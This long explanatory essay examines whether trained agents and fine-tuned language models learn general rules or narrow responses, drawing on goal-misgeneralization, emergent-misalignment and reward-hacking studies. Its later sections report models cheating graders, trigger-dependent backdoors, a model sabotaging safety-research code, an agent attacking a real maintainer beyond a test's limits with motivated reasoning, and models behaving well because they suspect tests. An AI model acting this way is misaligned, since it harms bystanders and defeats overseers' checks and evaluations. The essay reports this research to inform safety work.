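In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) restates Block's point that behaviour alone can't distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorized a table. He compares AI research today to psychology before the late 1950s, when many psychologists refused to discuss mental processes because nobody could observe them. Critics such as Chomsky helped to change that. Konigsberg wants AI researchers to keep behavioural tests but also study internal processes.

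The argument is correct if the table can be any size. But when the table is far too large for a model to store, as with sums of long numbers, correct answers to randomly chosen questions are enough to establish, without access to the model's internal values, that it uses steps shared across questions.

Telling one shared procedure from another is harder, but mistakes can help. In 36 + 59, a person who forgets the carry answers 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, would also answer 85 if its estimate were about ten too low. If the estimate were ten too high, it would answer 105, which forgetting a carry cannot produce. A tester who collected hundreds of wrong answers and found as many too high as too low would have good reason to doubt that forgotten carries were the cause.

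This works only for procedures that somebody has described well enough to predict their mistakes. Two procedures that make the same mistakes on the same inputs at the same rate cannot be told apart by their outputs. They may still respond differently to further training, as Morrison's two small networks did.

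## Learned goals in reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number, the reward, for what it achieves. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. High rewards, like right answers, leave open whether the agent has learned a general algorithm or a lookup table.

An agent has a rule-like goal if one general criterion guides its behaviour in new situations. It has a case-like goal if it has only learned responses to particular kinds of situation, with no single aim behind them. Neither term implies that the agent wants anything. Suppose an agent has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner:

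| Change to the maze | Aim: reach the cheese | Aim: reach the corner | Separate responses to familiar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves to the middle | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner | Depends on which familiar maze this one resembles |
| The agent starts from a new square | Still gets there | Still gets there | Often gets stuck or wanders |
| A wall blocks the usual route | Takes a detour | Takes a detour | Often gets stuck or wanders |

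A rule-like goal makes an agent more predictable but not necessarily safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a wrong measure of success, understanding its surroundings better can make matters worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorizing a few of them is not enough. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored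 the coin and went to the end of the level.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more such levels helped further. Even the agent trained without them missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports a 3.63 percent edge for its own standard agent, but suggests this may only be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

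Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right by letting it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Training had also produced a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same rewards.

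However, "move right" is barely an aim. In most levels, a habit of pressing the button to move right and jumping over obstacles would look the same as aiming for the end of the level. A better test would be a level where the only route to the end starts by going left. An agent that aimed for the end would go left, while one with the habit would get stuck.

The researchers' maze experiment is closer to such a test. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to that corner through new mazes. Reaching the corner takes different turns in each maze, so a fixed habit of movement can't explain the result.

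### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for it. In the new situation, the system must be capable of the intended task, its behaviour must not fit the intended goal, and it must fit some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally, so an agent with a case-like goal could meet this definition if its separate responses, taken together, happened to carry out some other task.

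In one of their examples of goal misgeneralization, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its input included the negative rewards it was receiving. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

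A less clear-cut case is an agent that collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes still collected too many shields and too few apples, but Shah and colleagues place its behaviour between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

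Langosco and colleagues use a definition that addresses the distinction between aims and responses more directly. An agent counts as goal-directed if its path is more probable assuming it pursues some goal than assuming it follows a policy without one. The negative logarithm of a probability is a code length, so this is also a comparison of description lengths.

In a small grid, the explanation of a policy that went to the goal's old location had a length of 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one. For a policy that had memorized a single route and moved randomly elsewhere, the lengths were 72 and 69, so the explanation without a goal was better. The method requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that this definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without specifying how low.

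### Does training favour a search for an aim?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training may produce networks that search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's goal would be rule-like, because the network would use the same objective to choose a plan in every situation.

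Writing down a route through a maze with 10,000 left-or-right choices can take 10,000 bits, but a program that searches any maze for a path takes only a few lines. If training favours short programs, it might find the search program even if the agent trains on only one maze.

The other argument concerns variety. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

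(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 and let a search cost ten times what it contributes, so that f(x) = 10x:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation if everything goes into search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

With these invented figures, search is the better investment once there are more than ten kinds of situation.

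Hubinger and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Searching takes time whenever the agent acts, so pressure for speed favours heuristics worked out in advance. In some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

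Another weakness of the argument is that it assumes every situation needs a completely different policy. It therefore compares search with what is in effect a lookup table of policies, and leaves out heuristics that work in many situations without search, such as keeping to the left wall of a maze. This makes the argument stronger against a lookup table than against an ensemble of heuristics.

Training can produce something like a search, though. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's design included no planning procedure or explicit model of the game. Yet simple classifiers could predict from its internal state where it would later push the boxes. The plans decoded this way grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets,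 and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be impossible. When the researchers altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed.

This is good evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the agent has a single general goal. A network could search competently but evaluate the results using many separate preferences. In Leela's chess network, for instance, a preference for safe moves sometimes overrode what its look-ahead had found.

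Others have tried to predict which goal an agent will learn by counting the candidates. As *counting arguments in ai safety* explains, such an argument starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Many goals fit any set of training rewards and only one is intended, so by this reasoning the agent will probably learn an unintended one.

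Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version of this argument about AI systems that scheme against people. They object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost always memorize their training data without generalizing. Yet networks do learn addition modulo 113, even though many other functions fit the training pairs. To get a probability from a count of candidates, we also need to know how likely training is to reach each one. But this objection gives no reason to expect the intended goal either. In CoinRun, for example, training favoured the goal of moving right over the intended goal of reaching the coin.

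### How many training examples must tell the goals apart?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about when a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training levels, and total reward per level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in average reward. If α is 1 percent, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

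In their experiments, a simulated mouse moved through mazes. When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, having the cheese and dish in different places in about 1 percent of levels was enough to prevent the wrong goal. The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

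They also tried methods that train the agent more on levels where its reward falls furthest below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short when the cheese has moved, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner mazes, all these methods prevented the failure when 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method, which received the best possible reward for each level from a separate program, was robust in every environment at every non-zero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in a harder task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward.

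Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents that had trained on more levels with the cheese away from the corner succeeded in more of the mazes. This increase should have been less gradual if each agent had simply aimed for either the corner or the cheese, although an agent heading for the corner will also pick up any cheese on its route.

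### One wrong aim or several cues?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Predicting that it would always reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of its aim. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 percent of the time. The agent responded to the number of steps to the cheese and also, after allowing for that, to the straight-line distance to the cheese from the fork where the two routes split.

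The researchers also found 11 grids of internal values that track the cheese. Changing a single value, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent to the place in the maze that the value represented, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. A list of separate responses would have no such value to change, so the agent's cheese-seeking is a general procedure. Other cues affect whether the agent uses that procedure.

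Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such cues in 298 agents. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the agent's other choices. Leaving out near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73 percent of pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never trained on.

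An agent can have consistent preferences without having a single simple aim. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds gave more weight to red. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. A model that included the first stage of training predicted preferences better than one that left it out.

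Brown and Young's figures also indicate that the agents' preferences come mostly from values shared between objects, as in a heuristic ensemble, rather than from a separate score for each object, as in a lookup table. Separate scores take 24 numbers per agent. Adding a value for the object's colour to a value for its shape takes only 10, and achieves about 88 percent of the separate scores' improvement over random guessing.

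A few general cues seem to explain these failures better than one wrong aim or a long list of responses. A sum of cues with fixed weights can still be a rule-like goal, however odd, because it ranks every object by the same criterion. To test whether an agent has such a goal, a tester could measure how it weighs cues against each other in one set of mazes, such as colour against shape or nearness against direction, and use those weights to predict its choices in mazes with different sizes and layouts. The goal is rule-like if the same weights work everywhere, and closer to case-like if each kind of maze needs its own.

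## How narrow training spreads in language models

Maze agents trained to find a red cross also came to prefer other crosses. Something similar can happen when developers fine-tune a language model, or train a finished model further on a small set of examples. The model may learn only how to handle cases like those examples, or it may acquire a broader trait that affects its answers to unrelated questions. On a case-like reading, fine-tuning should change little outside the training topic, while on a rule-like reading it should cause the same kind of change everywhere.

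### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then gave the model prompts unrelated to code, one of which was a user's remark about being bored (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). On eight of these prompts, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as recommending dangerous things or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues picked the eight prompts themselves, so 20 percent is not a rate for conversation in general.

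The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version almost never gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, so the code itself can't explain the spread. The two versions differed in whether the reply deceived the user, and the model seems to have learned something about that.

In another version, the training replies contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions too, but only when the trigger was present. So a model can learn a trait that affects its answers on many topics but still depends on one narrow cue.

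### Why the broad trait is easier to learn

A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would fit the training examples just as well as a broadly misaligned one. In work first published in 2025 and later titled *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training doesn't produce the narrower model. They trained on bad medical advice instead of code, and ordinary fine-tuning made the model misaligned in general. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other topics.

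They then compared the two results in two ways:

- Efficiency is how far the training loss falls for a change of a given size in the weights. The general solution reached a lower loss.
- Stability is how well a solution withstands small random changes to what the model has learned. The loss rose less for the general solution.

This resembles what happened in the small networks that learned addition modulo 113, where rotation produced the same answers as memorization with smaller weights. But those networks had to learn their method from scratch, while the language model had already learned from its original training text how harmful or careless people write. Fine-tuning may only have had to strengthen what the model had already learned.

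Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. A run that reached a narrow solution should have had a low training loss and behaved well on other topics. But no run behaved meaningfully better on other topics than the rest at an equal or lower loss. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so other training methods might still find a narrow solution.

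They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training of any kind weakening the model's earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning a bad trait from the new examples.

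### Harmless data

Even harmless training data can have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, released in December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then began to answer questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. A list of old bird names has no entry about telegraphs, so the model must have used its existing knowledge of when people used such names.

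Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran a similar test with better controls. They wrote 200 questions about economics and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all dry, academic and defensible. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved it to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and fine-tuning it on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The models also shifted, though less, on everyday subjects such as holiday plans. They barely moved on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so fine-tuning had not simply disturbed all their answers. Fine-tuning on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right.

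Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without changing any weights. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but less. The associations were therefore already in the model, and fine-tuning strengthened them.

A single political identity explains the direction of these shifts but does worse on extreme views. Graham and colleagues used two sets of 85 prompts, one meant to draw out hard-right views and one hard-left views, and had another model score the answers for extremity from 0 to 1:

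| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning model became more extreme in both directions by about the same amount. It may have become more likely to agree with leading prompts, which is a different trait from being right-wing. In another experiment, a model trained to appreciate classical music in a snobbish tone moved to the right on most subjects but to the left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that the training data resembled a snobbish music professor, whose politics are hard to guess. That is plausible, but one can nearly always think of a character who fits the results after seeing them.

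### Predicting how far a trait spreads

A rule-like reading is more useful if it gives numbers in advance. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, under many different training settings. They measured how often each model gave unsafe advice in the domain it had trained on and in others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself. The two rates were related by

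Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The numbers α and β depend on the two domains. For medicine and do-it-yourself, a single line accounted for 97 percent of the variation across all the models and settings.

If the models had learned only separate medical cases, β would be zero, because worse medical advice would not affect advice about anything else. α would be 0 and β would be 1 if they had learned one trait that showed equally everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues found close to this pattern when they trained models on excessive flattery. Unsafe advice was usually between these two cases, carrying over regularly but at a reduced rate.

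Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved models along the same line. Less unsafe advice elsewhere then came at the price of learning the training examples less well. Changing which layers could learn had a different effect. With only the first three layers of the network open to change, β for medicine and do-it-yourself was 0.63, and with only the last three it was 0.37. The table shows what this difference means if α is −1 in both cases, a value invented for the example:

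| Unsafe in the trained domain | Unsafe elsewhere, first layers trained | Unsafe elsewhere, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

Training the last layers limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. For unsafe advice, training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains. This may be because all the later layers build on what an early layer does, so changing an early layer can affect more answers. For flattery, however, it made little difference which layers were trained.

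The line is also less reliable for a new model than for the models used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the typical prediction accounted for 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent in flattery. OLMo 3 hardly carried unsafe advice over from sports to medicine, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

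### Uneven spread

Averages over a domain hide large differences between questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a fine-tuned model's harmlessness score ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. They could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores from the model's internal state while reading each question before fine-tuning, so the effect of the new training depended partly on how the model already represented the question.

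*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the test questions have a similar underlying structure to the training prompts, and when they leave more room for a harmful answer. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. If the model had a single harmful aim, prompt length should not affect that rate. These results better fit an ensemble of heuristics, in which the new training strengthens some widely shared cues that different prompts activate to different degrees.

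### From one cheat to other tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, in 12 percent of trials, tried to sabotage code for safety research.

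As with insecure code, the spread depended on how the training was framed. When the training prompts said that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misconduct. A case-like reading can't explain this, because the model learned the same tricks in both versions. Later safety training with ordinary chat prompts had a more case-like effect than the original training. It made the model behave well in chat-like tests but left much of the misconduct in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

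Cheating can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents to report any such test and forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams where agents could read one another's earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

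Vaid then gave agents a second problem, with no teammates' work to read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The second problem had a different faulty test, so agents could not reuse the earlier code and had to apply the general idea. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent still being able to see the earlier conversation.

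In larger networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. No work in those networks carried an "accepted" mark, which may be why the cheating did not carry over. Elsewhere in the study, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents in teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to read, only 4 of 68 cheated. The agents may have generalized a belief about what the graders would allow more than a tendency to cheat. The model also matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

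### What a model says and what it does

A model that has learned a general rule against harming people should both state the rule and follow it. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a model's actions can differ from the rules it states. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the limits of the test that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

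During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have had a sound rule and been wrong about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it was left to continue its task, it went on attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16.

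An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the notes also told the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. So the model could hold back when told to, but it did not conclude that it should from the facts alone, even though it recognized them as decisive when questioned.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't confirm this because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the learning was case-like, with one set of responses for questions about conduct and another for conduct itself. Their explanation also fits the difference between chat and agent tasks that MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

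The conduct also fits a rule, but not the one the model stated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should have supported both conclusions. They call this motivated reasoning and think its most likely source is a drive to complete the assigned task. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an out-of-bounds attack in 60 percent of runs. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles instead of harm. The rule "complete the task by whatever means are available" would have predicted this conduct better than the model's own statements did. Anthropic found a similar combination of biased reasoning and recklessness in separate incidents involving its models.

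Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. In many runs, the models' written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people, so some of the gap may be a failure of performance, in which a model has the right rule but does not apply it while doing another task.

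Newer Claude models did much better in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5 attempted an attack in 1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment. They may have learned a more general rule against such attacks or a narrower one about behaving well in tests, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

### When the rule-like reading predicts better

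The two readings are often useful for predicting different things. If somebody fine-tunes several models on unsafe medical advice, the strength of that one trait predicts well which of them will give the most unsafe advice about home repairs. It predicts much less well which questions a particular model will answer badly, and the details of the prompt are more useful for that. The rule-like reading also correctly predicts that changing the apparent purpose of the training examples will change what spreads, even if the replies stay the same.

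It has done worst at predicting how a model will act from the principles the model states, especially in long tasks. A record of what the model did in similar tasks is better evidence of how it will act than its answers to questions about right and wrong.

The successes also look more impressive in hindsight. Before publishing their results, Betley and colleagues asked experts to predict the outcome of such experiments, and the experts did not foresee the broad misalignment. In a fair test, somebody must name the trait before seeing how the model behaves. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind. A language model first lists its predictions from the training data alone, then is told what behaviour the data were meant to produce and rates how surprising that behaviour is.
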